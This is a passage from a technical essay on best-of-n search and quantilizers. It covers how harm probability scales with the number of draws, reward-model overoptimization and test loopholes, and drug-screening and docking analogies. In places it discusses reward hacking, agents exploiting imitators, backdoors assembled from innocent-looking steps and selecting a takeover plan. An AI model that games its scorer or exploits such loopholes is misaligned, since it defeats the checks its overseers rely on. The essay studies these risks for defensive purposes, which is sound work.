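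- If harmful candidates score lowest, the search practically never returns one.

With a million draws, the cap np equals 1, so it no longer limits the probability of harm. If harmful candidates score highest, the search returns one 63% of the time.

A convex payoff is a reason to make that many draws. The next table shows the worst-case chance of harm alongside the average payoffs from the earlier doubling example.

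| Candidates | Average payoff of the best | Highest chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 190 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 470 | 1 in 100 |

The number of candidates, n, determines both how far the search reaches into the tail and the limit on harm. Each extra draw adds no more payoff than the last, while the chance of harm grows almost in proportion to n as long as that chance is small. In the worst case, going from 10 candidates to 100 is worthwhile if the loss from a harmful result is less than about a million in the table's units, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 is worthwhile only if the loss is less than about 18,000.

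Making the generator safer doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm either. Suppose the value of the best candidate grows as n^0.4, as in de Treville and colleagues' venture-capital estimate, and worst-case expected harm grows in proportion to n. An operator who counts this harm in full will stop when one more draw would add as much harm as value. If a safer generator cuts the harm per draw to a tenth, the operator will make about 46 times as many draws, and both the expected harm and the value of the best candidate will rise to about 4.6 times their previous levels. The operator is better off, but people who bear the harm without sharing the value are worse off. A fixed ceiling on n would prevent this but would also give up some value.

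Another way to allow more draws is to screen out harmful candidates before ranking the rest. A screen that removes 99% of them, and nothing else, makes a search with 100 times as many draws about as safe as before. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse searches that use a learned safety model as the screen. If unsafe candidates that pass the screen make up 1% of draws and score above every safe candidate, the search returns one 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. The safety model can be very accurate on average and still fail here, because the search selects for its few mistakes. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the results statistically close to the screened distribution limits the risk however many candidates the search draws. This does not remove the unsafe candidates that pass the screen,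 and it gives up some of the extreme tail.

### Whether the generator is harmless to begin with

All of these limits are multiples of the generator's own rate of harm. If one candidate in a hundred is harmful, best-of-100 can return a harmful one up to 63% of the time. Measuring a very low rate is also hard. To be 95% confident that harmful candidates are rarer than one in a million, a developer would have to inspect about three million draws and find no harmful ones, and would have to recognize harm in every case.

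An obvious choice of generator is a model that imitates people we trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitator can be less safe than the people it copies. In an unfamiliar situation, a good statistical imitator doesn't know what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The ideal imitator studied in the paper gives more weight to behaviour that a short program can describe, and a program for "maximize this reward from now on" is short. If that policy takes only 20 more bits to describe than ordinary behaviour, the imitator gives it a weight of at least roughly 2^−20, or one in a million.

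More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that after such an event, an agent can follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the people it imitates were. They also trained an agent with reinforcement learning, penalizing its divergence from Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent exploited the model's tendency to keep some probability on simple behaviour, and they call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

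*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that does not need a single trusted generator. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the method draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no candidate within R rounds, it returns no answer.

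With three models and s = 2, the method always accepts a candidate to which all three assign the same probability. If one model assigns a candidate 1,000 times the probability that each of the other two does, the method accepts it 0.3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. R therefore multiplies the bound on risk, as n does in best-of-n sampling. If a search drew n candidates this way and kept the best, its risk would be at most nR times that average.

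The method tends to reject anything that only one model would produce, including work of genius, because a malicious model could produce something equally unusual. This drawback matters most where payoffs are convex. Even harmless language models may overlap so little in their long outputs that the method often returns nothing.

### Unlikely plans made of likely steps

A search can also apply selection to each step of a plan. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system chooses the best of 10 options at each of six steps, no single step becomes more than 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of six can become a million (10^6) times as likely. In software, ordinary-looking lines can add up to a backdoor that the generator would almost never have written in one go.

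If a plan's harm is the sum of the harms of its steps, the limit of 10 still holds for the total. The limit fails when the harm comes from the combination of steps. Choosing among 10 complete plans, each written without selection along the way, avoids this problem because no plan can exceed 10 times its base probability. But this method favors the best sequence less strongly, and matching a million-fold preference for it would take about a million complete plans.

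Risk also accumulates across separate runs, though more slowly. If one candidate in a million is harmful, 1,000 runs of best-of-1,000 make a million draws in total. In the worst case, the chance of at least one harmful result is again 63%, the same as for one run with a million draws. A company that offers such a search to the public should therefore compare the generator's rate of harm with the total number of draws by all its users, not just the number in each run.

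### A perfect optimizer with few output bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer that can send only a few bits. An optimizer with b bits of output chooses among 2^b messages. The argument shows, in two steps, that it does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−b:

- Make a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. Among the first few multiples of 2^b draws, there is almost certainly one from the top 2^−b. The optimizer can name it with about b bits, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer.
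- Suppose the base distribution gives every strategy that takes b bits to describe a probability of at least about 2^−b, as a random program would. The optimizer's best strategy then has enough probability to fill the quantilizer's top fraction, so everything in that fraction is at least as good.

Both steps hold only up to a constant number of extra bits. Since many safety researchers doubt that limiting an AI's output would make it safe, these critics conclude that quantilizing won't either.

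The first step works for any base distribution, but the second needs one that resembles random programs. If the generator imitates people, the strategy an optimizer would choose to send may have a probability far below 2^−b. The bits can then only pick an item from a list the generator wrote. The filter contributes about 10 bits when it picks from 1,000 candidates and about 20 when it picks from a million. Ten bits are too few to specify a plan for taking over a computer network, but enough to pick one out if the generator has already written it.

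How worrying the equivalence is therefore depends on the generator. Cohen and colleagues' result makes it more worrying, because in unfamiliar situations an ideal imitator gives noticeable weight to anything a short program can describe. We think the argument is a good reason to distrust deep searches with a generator whose rare outputs nobody understands, but a much weaker objection to choosing among a few hundred candidates in a familiar domain.

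### Whether selection adds any safety

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, argues that selection does little for safety. A system that draws one sample is about as safe and capable as the people it imitates. Drawing more samples makes it more capable, but it does so by reaching less likely outputs, which people have less reason to trust. For example, a model asked for brilliant biology might, in a rare sample, write as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The essay adds that selection is expensive because the number of samples grows exponentially with the bits of optimization, so the money may be better spent on a larger model.

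A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a trusted distribution, not safer than the generative model underneath. The claim covers cases where that distribution really is safe and light filtering is enough. This seems right to us, because selection by an imperfect score can't be relied on to make a generator safer. So the useful comparison is with other ways of getting an equally good result, such as a maximizing agent or a more capable generator.

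Prompting is one of those other ways, and its effect on risk is harder to track. The essay suggests asking the model to write as an "extremely capable person". In the ideal case, this conditions the base distribution on a rare kind of author, and the same arithmetic applies as for a quantilizer. If one text in 10,000 has such an author, the prompt can make a harmful text up to 10,000 times as likely. Nobody knows the true fraction, and real models follow this rule only roughly. A developer who draws 1,000 candidates knows that selecting among them multiplies the probability of harm by at most 1,000, but this multiplies whatever rate of harm the prompt has already produced.

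## Selecting with an imperfect score

The earlier estimates of what extra candidates are worth assumed a perfect filter, but real filters make mistakes. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, may overrate long answers, and a test suite may miss a bug. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for these mistakes as well as for quality.

Selection favors candidates that the filter mistakenly scores too high, even if nothing in the generator aims at those mistakes. An agent that maximized the score might look for flaws in the filter on purpose. A search finds only the flaws that the generator's candidates happen to expose, but a larger n tends to expose more of them.

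### The winner's score is too high

The mildest consequence of selecting with an imperfect score is that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, as Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of it by an average of 0.85. With 1,000 options, the average shortfall is 3.24.

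The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the analyst then often picks the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledge in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* that it weakens more slowly than the original article reported. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the article had 0.22). If they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

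Correcting the winner's estimated score is easier than improving the choice, and it does not change which option won. A fresh test of the winner gives an unbiased estimate because the new error did not affect the selection. When a fresh test is impossible, analysts can use the confidence intervals that *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) developed for options picked by optimization.

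Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value of a typical option, and moves noisier estimates proportionally more. If all scores are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the winner can change. Suppose typical candidates are worth 0, candidate A scores 3 on a rough test, and candidate B scores 2 on a better one. If true value accounts for 25% of the variance in the rough test's scores and 64% in the better test's, A's expected value is 0.75 and B's is 1.28, so B is the better choice.

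### How much of the selection reaches true value

A short formula gives the true quality of the winner. Suppose score S and true value V are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure each in its own standard deviations above its average. Then

V = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is normal with mean 0 and independent of S. Selection acts only on S, so E still averages zero among the winners. The best of n candidates has an average score of m(n), the normal maximum from the earlier table, so

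average true value of the winner = r·m(n).

| Candidates | Perfect score | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 |

When a filter's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 has a true value about 1.6 standard deviations above average. A filter with a correlation of 0.8 reaches about 2.0 with only 100 candidates. The weaker filter would need nearly 20,000 candidates to match that, so improving the filter is often a better use of money than drawing more candidates.

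The formula also shows how much the winning score can overstate the candidate's true value. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of the true value. The best of 1,000 candidates then appears to be 6.5 standard deviations of true value above average, but is really 1.6 above.

When the payoff is convex, these errors reduce it sharply. In the earlier example, where each extra point of quality doubles the payoff, choosing the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates yields about 310 on average with a perfect score, about 215 at a correlation of 0.8, and about 120 at a correlation of 0.5. A perfect score would yield 100 from ten candidates.

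In this model, though, adding candidates never does harm, because r·m(n) keeps rising with n as long as r is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, noting that true value would always rise with the score if normally distributed noise were the only problem. True value fell in their experiments, so something else must have been going wrong.

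### Errors with heavy tails

One possible cause is a score that is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose true value is normally distributed and the score is exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 gets a score of 100 whatever its quality. If the search draws any of these candidates, it returns one of them, which is no better than a random draw. The winner's average true value is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 candidates, 2.3 with 100, 1.2 with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. It peaks at around 140 candidates.

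Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true value plus an independent error, keep only candidates that score above a threshold, and let the threshold rise. The outcome depends on the tails:

- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the surviving candidates grows without limit.
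- If the error's tail is heavy, and heavy enough compared with the tail of true value, the average true value of the surviving candidates falls back to the generator's own average.

The reason is that an extreme score requires an extreme true value, an extreme error or some of both. When errors have the heavier tail, a single enormous error is by far the most likely explanation for an enormous score. Convexity helps somewhat if it comes from heavy-tailed quality, because true value is then more likely to explain extreme scores. If quality is normally distributed and only the payoff is convex, heavy-tailed error still explains the scores once they are extreme enough.

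Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the better model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. A direct search for text that would fool the model found only modest improvements, in strings that the chat model would practically never write. Heavy tails may still exist, because they could not search all possible texts.

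The theorem requires errors to be independent of true value as well as thin-tailed. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1. For candidates in between, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have thin tails and average zero at every true value, but almost all of the highest scores go to candidates in the noisy middle group. Very strict selection therefore almost always picks candidates worth no more than 1 and passes over better ones.

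### The best number of candidates

Heavy tails are a special case. Huang and colleagues, whose measure of coverage appeared earlier, bound the loss from best-of-n sampling for any kind of error. Let ε² be the average squared difference between score and true value over the generator's ordinary candidates. Let C be the coverage number, which is high when good answers are rare, and let R be the largest possible true value. Up to constant factors, the expected shortfall from the desired distribution of answers is at most

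R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided n is at least a constant times C·ln(R/ε).

The 1/n term is the loss from not having drawn a good enough candidate, and it shrinks as the search grows. The √n term is the loss from selecting candidates partly for errors in their scores, and it follows from the cap in the previous section. Since best-of-n makes no candidate more than n times as likely, the average squared error among its results is at most n·ε², so the average error is at most √n·ε.

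The best n balances the two losses and is proportional to (R·C·ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is lowest at about 160 candidates, where it equals 0.19. A more accurate filter makes it worthwhile to search more candidates. If the filter's typical error were ten times smaller, the best n would be about 740 and the bound would fall to 0.04.

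Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches the upper bound. For any n, there are problems with good coverage on which best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²). Even with the best choice of n, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. The proofs use problems where the filter's errors fall on rare candidates that a large search will find. A filter whose errors fall elsewhere can do much better, so the theorem gives a reason to check a deep search but doesn't imply that the search will fail.

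Best-of-n does about as well as any method when the generator gives reasonable probability to every answer one would want, not just most of them. Huang and colleagues think this explains why best-of-n often did well in their experiments, where answers were either right or wrong.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization begins when a higher score starts to mean lower true value. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every level of selection, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and used them to filter the outputs of a GPT-3-style generator.

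As n increased, the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, the gain in true score closely followed

d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the filter. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n moves past the peak slowly. If the peak is at 1,000 candidates, the formula implies that the gain disappears only at about 50 billion. An operator who draws two or three times too many candidates therefore loses little of the gain.

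With larger filters, the true score peaked higher and declined more gently. Filters trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, since its ordinary answers were already better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. So in this experiment, a stronger generator did not make it safer to select more aggressively with the same filter.

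Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the filter was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a filter may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. The reward models they tested seemed to have thin-tailed errors, so they suspect that the errors depend on true value, and that the features that inflate a filter's score also make answers worse.

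Later experiments showed the same rise and fall when the true value was whether an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When Phi-3-Mini generated the answers and the filter was OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy ended 5.6% below that of a single draw. With the same generator and a 7-billion-parameter filter, accuracy ended 13.1% above that of a single draw.

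In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each GSM8K problem, and OASST selected one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The generators and filters in these experiments were small, so current systems may well peak at very different numbers of candidates.

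Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that as n grows, true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. This would make the best n easy to find, but the claim fails for some patterns of errors. Suppose the only candidates with any value are those that score between the 90th and 99th percentiles and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good candidate 71% of the time at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. The conclusion holds if average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is plausible for many filters but worth checking.

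### Tests that accept wrong answers

Many filters only accept or reject. A programmer might ask a model for one program after another until one passes the tests. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and f the probability that it is wrong and passes. The accepted program is then correct with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts it took. At p = 10% and f = 2%, that is 83%, so allowing more attempts would not make this search as reliable as a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

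Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's original tests as the filter and a much more thorough set of tests to determine which accepted programs worked. Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

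The ceiling for a whole set of tasks can fall as the number of attempts grows. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where p is small and a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a value of −4. For all four models they examined in detail, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer, even if computing was free. With smaller penalties for wrong programs, the best limit varied widely between models.

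If a wrong acceptance loses c times as much as a correct one gains, accepting a candidate is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 80% at c = 4 and about 1% at c = 0.01. Convex payoffs lower c as long as someone can catch the mistakes cheaply afterwards. A chemist can follow up 100 false leads to find one valuable drug, but a company that installs software without further checks may suffer a large loss from a single false acceptance.

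### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop at a chosen number of candidates, n. Khalaf and colleagues provide a method that estimates the best n from a sample of candidates with both scores and true values. Establishing the true values costs money and may require a slower, more expensive judge. The best n also varies between prompts, so any single choice is a compromise. And a sample of a few thousand candidates contains almost no information about errors that occur once in a million draws, though these errors matter most in a very deep search.

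Another remedy is to select less sharply. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also analyse, draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λ·sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, they made the score misleading only for the top 5% of candidates. A well-chosen λ then gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

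Soft selection loses a lot of payoff if the filter is good. With a perfect, normally distributed score and 1,000 candidates, λ = 2 lowers the average quality of the result from 3.24 standard deviations to about 2. Under the doubling payoff, this roughly halves the average payoff.

Pessimistic methods are meant to discount only suspect scores. Huang and colleagues' version sets a cutoff and makes a candidate's chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A strength setting limits how much likelier any candidate can become, however large n is. Extra draws cannot push the result below a guaranteed level, and with the right setting the method achieves the best possible worst-case loss. But the right setting depends on the coverage and the filter's error, which are usually unknown. On GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, the method turned OASST's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With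 the 7-billion-parameter filter it gained 12.4%, slightly less than plain best-of-n, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative, since it holds back all unusual answers whether or not the filter misjudges them. They adjust each candidate's score separately:

1. Train a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features.
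2. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar kinds of text.
3. Subtract a multiple of that error from the score, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

The adjustment raised peak accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. It about doubles the computation needed to score each candidate. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the adjustment moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so part of the benefit may come from favouring correctly formatted answers.

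On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. This method peaked at 22.9%, and adding the reward model lowered the peak to 18.5%. Familiarity is a sensible guide on school problems, where correct solutions tend to look alike. Where payoffs are convex, though, penalizing unfamiliar answers may, like consensus sampling, discard the best result because it is unusual.

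A fourth remedy is to combine several scores. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with true value and their errors are independent, averaging four of them raises the correlation to 0.76. If half of each score's error variance is common to all of them, the average of four reaches only 0.59, and adding more scores cannot raise it above 0.63. If candidates are ranked by their lowest score instead of the average, a bad candidate ranks high only when every score overrates it, but this does not help with a flaw that all the scores share.

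Reward models tend to share flaws because developers train them on similar data, and Gao and colleagues note that they are substantially correlated. Khalaf and colleagues say that ensembles and other existing remedies have had mixed results. Running k filters also takes up to k times as much work as running one, so an ensemble is most worthwhile when its members work differently, as a test suite and a human reviewer do.

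### Exact filters

For some tasks, the filter never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so any proof it accepts establishes the stated theorem, barring a bug in the checker. Stroebl and colleagues therefore classify proof checkers as oracles. A checker may reject some good attempts or fail to finish checking them, but the search can usually make up for this by generating more.

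With an exact filter, ε is zero and the error term in Huang and colleagues' bound vanishes. Results then don't get worse as n grows, and only coverage and compute limit the search. Even an unreliable or deceptive generator cannot get a false proof past an exact proof checker.

The checker does not test whether the theorem is the one people wanted, though. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is easy. If one candidate in 1,000 uses this loophole and one in 100,000 is a genuine sorting program with a valid proof, about 99% of the accepted candidates will be useless. The p/(p + f) ceiling applies here too, with f now coming from the wording of the problem. The ceiling is lowest for hard problems, where genuine solutions are rare and a loophole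 may be much easier to find.

The developer can close the loophole by also requiring that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Checking one short statement is much less work than checking thousands of candidates, and people can do it before the search begins. They still have to notice what the statement leaves out, including properties such as speed or memory use that a proof of correct output doesn't cover. Nobody can write a formal statement that a molecule will be a good drug or that a company will succeed, so searches in those fields have to rely on scores that are sometimes wrong.

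## Screening molecules: large libraries and cheap tests

For decades, drug companies have used imperfect scores to search for new drugs. In high-throughput screening, robots run a small biological test, called an assay, on every compound in a stored library, and chemists follow up the compounds with the strongest response. The library is the generator and the assays are the filter. Neither the compounds nor the assays pursue a goal, so any overoptimization in drug screening comes from selection alone.

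### From 1.65 million compounds to 44

*Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS against intra-macrophage survival* (Miljkovic, Lozano et al., 2023) describes a search for a new kind of drug against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. *Shigella* survives by breaking out of the immune cells that swallow it, and the researchers wanted compounds that would prevent the escape. They infected human immune cells with bacteria that carried a gene for a light-emitting enzyme, added one compound to each batch of cells, and measured the light 18 hours later, with less light indicating fewer surviving bacteria.

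| Stage | Compounds left |
| --- | --- |
| Library | 1,650,000 |
| One test of each compound (primary assay) | 23,118 |
| Repeat tests (confirmation) and chemical review | 3,976 |
| Tests at several doses | 868 |
| Counter-screens and further chemical review | 44 |

The primary assay passed 1.4% of the library, an ordinary rate given the range of 0.1% to 4% in *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia*. When the team tested 20,721 of these hits twice more, only about one in ten worked again. The team then used counter-screens to look for compounds that had reduced the light for the wrong reason, such as poisoning the human cells or blocking the light-emitting enzyme. About one compound in 37,500 survived the whole process.

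Chemists then make and test variants of the survivors. For example, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, began with compounds that bound weakly to a cannabinoid receptor and found variants that were 10 to 140 times as potent.

### False signals that repeat

Repeating a test removes hits caused by random errors, such as a robot dispensing the wrong amount. It does not remove compounds that interfere with the assay, because they interfere every time. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* describes some that disturb the light measurement, some that clump together, and some that react chemically with whatever protein is present. It adds that compounds of no use to chemists typically dominate a set of screening hits.

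In a search for drugs that block an enzyme called 3MST, a counter-screen removed most of the hits that had passed a repeat test. *Discovery and Mechanistic Characterization of Selective Inhibitors of H2S-producing Enzyme* reports that the primary assay reduced 174,118 compounds to 2,417, and the repeat test reduced those to 917. The researchers then ran the counter-screen, a test without the enzyme, to find compounds that reacted with the other ingredients. Only 146 passed, so 84% of the repeated hits were false or at least suspect. Nine of the 146 had an effect that grew with the dose.

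*Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* found the same weakness of repeat tests in PubChem, a public database of assay results. Activity in unusually many primary assays is often a sign of interference, yet about 93% of the compounds that showed this pattern were also active in confirmatory assays.

Interfering compounds take up much of the top of the list because they are more common than real drugs. If one compound in 10,000 blocks the target, one in 100 interferes with the assay, and both kinds always pass, 99% of the hits are false. As with programs that pass incomplete tests, drawing more candidates does not reduce that share.

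### Why the cheap tests come first

Suppose a library of one million compounds contains ten good ones, and an accurate test costs $1,000 per compound. Testing the whole library this way would cost $1 billion. Now suppose two cheaper tests go first.

| Test | Cost per compound | Good compounds passed | Bad compounds passed | Left afterwards | Cost of stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | $0.10 | 80% | 1% | 8 good, 10,000 bad | $100,000 |
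| Better | $10 | 90% | 5% | 7 good, 500 bad | $100,000 |
| Accurate | $1,000 | 100% | 0% | 7 good | $507,000 |

The three stages together cost about $707,000, or 1,400 times less, but they lose about three good compounds. Where payoffs are convex, this can be serious, because one of the three may have been the best in the library and nobody retests what the quick test rejected.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) explains why stages combine so well. Each test multiplies the ratio of good to bad compounds by the share of good ones it passes divided by the share of bad ones it passes. Here the quick test multiplies the ratio by 80 and the better test by 18, so together they raise it from one good compound per 100,000 bad ones to about one per 70.

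The second multiplication depends on the tests having different errors, as does the gain from averaging several scores. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test can even lower the share of good compounds among the survivors if it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with the final outcome. Counter-screens work well because they have little in common with the primary assay.

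Computers have added even cheaper stages before laboratory testing. Physical screening usually stops at about two million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*. Docking programs can score billions, including molecules that nobody has made but a supplier could make to order. The program fits a three-dimensional model of each molecule into the protein in many positions and shapes, over half a million per molecule in one of Rachman and colleagues' screens, and estimates how well it binds. One public database covers 11 protein targets, with 6.3 billion molecules docked and 3,729 tested in the laboratory, or one test for every 1.7 million dockings (medchemash, *virtual screening validated*).

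Docking every molecule in the largest libraries takes too much computation, so researchers add another filter before docking. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) dock a random sample, look for molecules that resemble the best ones, dock those, and repeat. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, this method found 80% of the top-scoring ones after docking 0.15% of the library.

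### What happens as docking libraries grow

In an early success in 2019, Jiankun Lyu and others docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* reports that 24% of the molecules they tested were active, and one was potent at 180 picomolar, an extremely low concentration.

In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) measured how results change with library size. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors and drew random sub-libraries from the results. Each time the library grew tenfold, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The best of n draws from an exponential distribution also improves logarithmically as n grows.

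The very highest scores improved faster than that because they were inflated by errors in the docking program, such as a wrong electric charge or a misplaced hydrogen atom. When the library for one receptor reached 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had the hydrogen error. Below the top 100,000, such errors almost disappeared.

Lyu and colleagues explain the crowding with arithmetic. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that outranks every genuine molecule, and a laboratory can test 100 molecules. A library of one million contains 10 artefacts, which take up a tenth of the tests. A library of one billion contains 10,000, enough to take up every test. The artefacts crowd out genuine molecules even though the generator is no worse and the filter is the same, because the number of artefacts grows with the library while the number of tests stays fixed.

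Fixing the docking program helps only with errors that someone has already noticed. These artefacts are too rare to appear in the usual trial runs, and they differ from one protein to the next. Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from several bands of the ranking, down to the millionth place, instead of only from the top. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among 100 chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Choosing lower-ranked molecules loses little if the docking score can't distinguish among the top million.

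Another remedy is to rescore the top molecules by a different method, as *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) proposes. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes the main experiment. The researchers took 128 untested molecules with very high docking scores against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics. A second scoring method, which treats the surrounding water differently, flagged 39 of them as suspicious. None of those 39 worked in the laboratory, while 51 of the other 89 did.

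This is strong evidence that two scores with different flaws can be used to correct each other's errors. But when the researchers applied the method to nine earlier screens of other proteins, it wrongly flagged one potent molecule in each of three. A project that depends on a single outstanding molecule might therefore want to test a few of the flagged ones too.

### Laboratory tests of larger libraries

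A better docking score is useful only if the molecule works. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC with an earlier screen of 99 million. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found 50 times as many inhibitors. But the researchers tested 1,521 molecules from the larger library and only 44 from the smaller, so most of the fiftyfold increase came from testing more molecules. Hit rates stabilized only when several hundred molecules were tested, so the hit rate from the 44 is an unreliable baseline.

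Mailhot and colleagues made a more even comparison on the same enzyme, between 187 tested molecules from their 13.2-billion-molecule library and the 187 tested molecules with the best docking scores from the 1.7-billion-molecule screen. The larger library yielded 27 inhibitors with potency below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the smaller one. Its best inhibitor was almost four times as potent as the best of those 11. The smaller screen had found a better inhibitor outside its top 187, but it ranked 391st by docking score among the molecules tested.

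Rachman and colleagues report a hit rate of about 17% at the cannabinoid receptor for libraries of both 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. Yet the best molecule from the larger library bound over 14 times as strongly as the best from the smaller one. Part of that gap comes from testing 290 molecules from the larger library and only 34 from the smaller, and the two screens also used different shapes of the receptor. Even so, a hit rate is a poor summary when payoffs are convex, because two searches with the same hit rate can have very different best results.

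### A better test or a larger library

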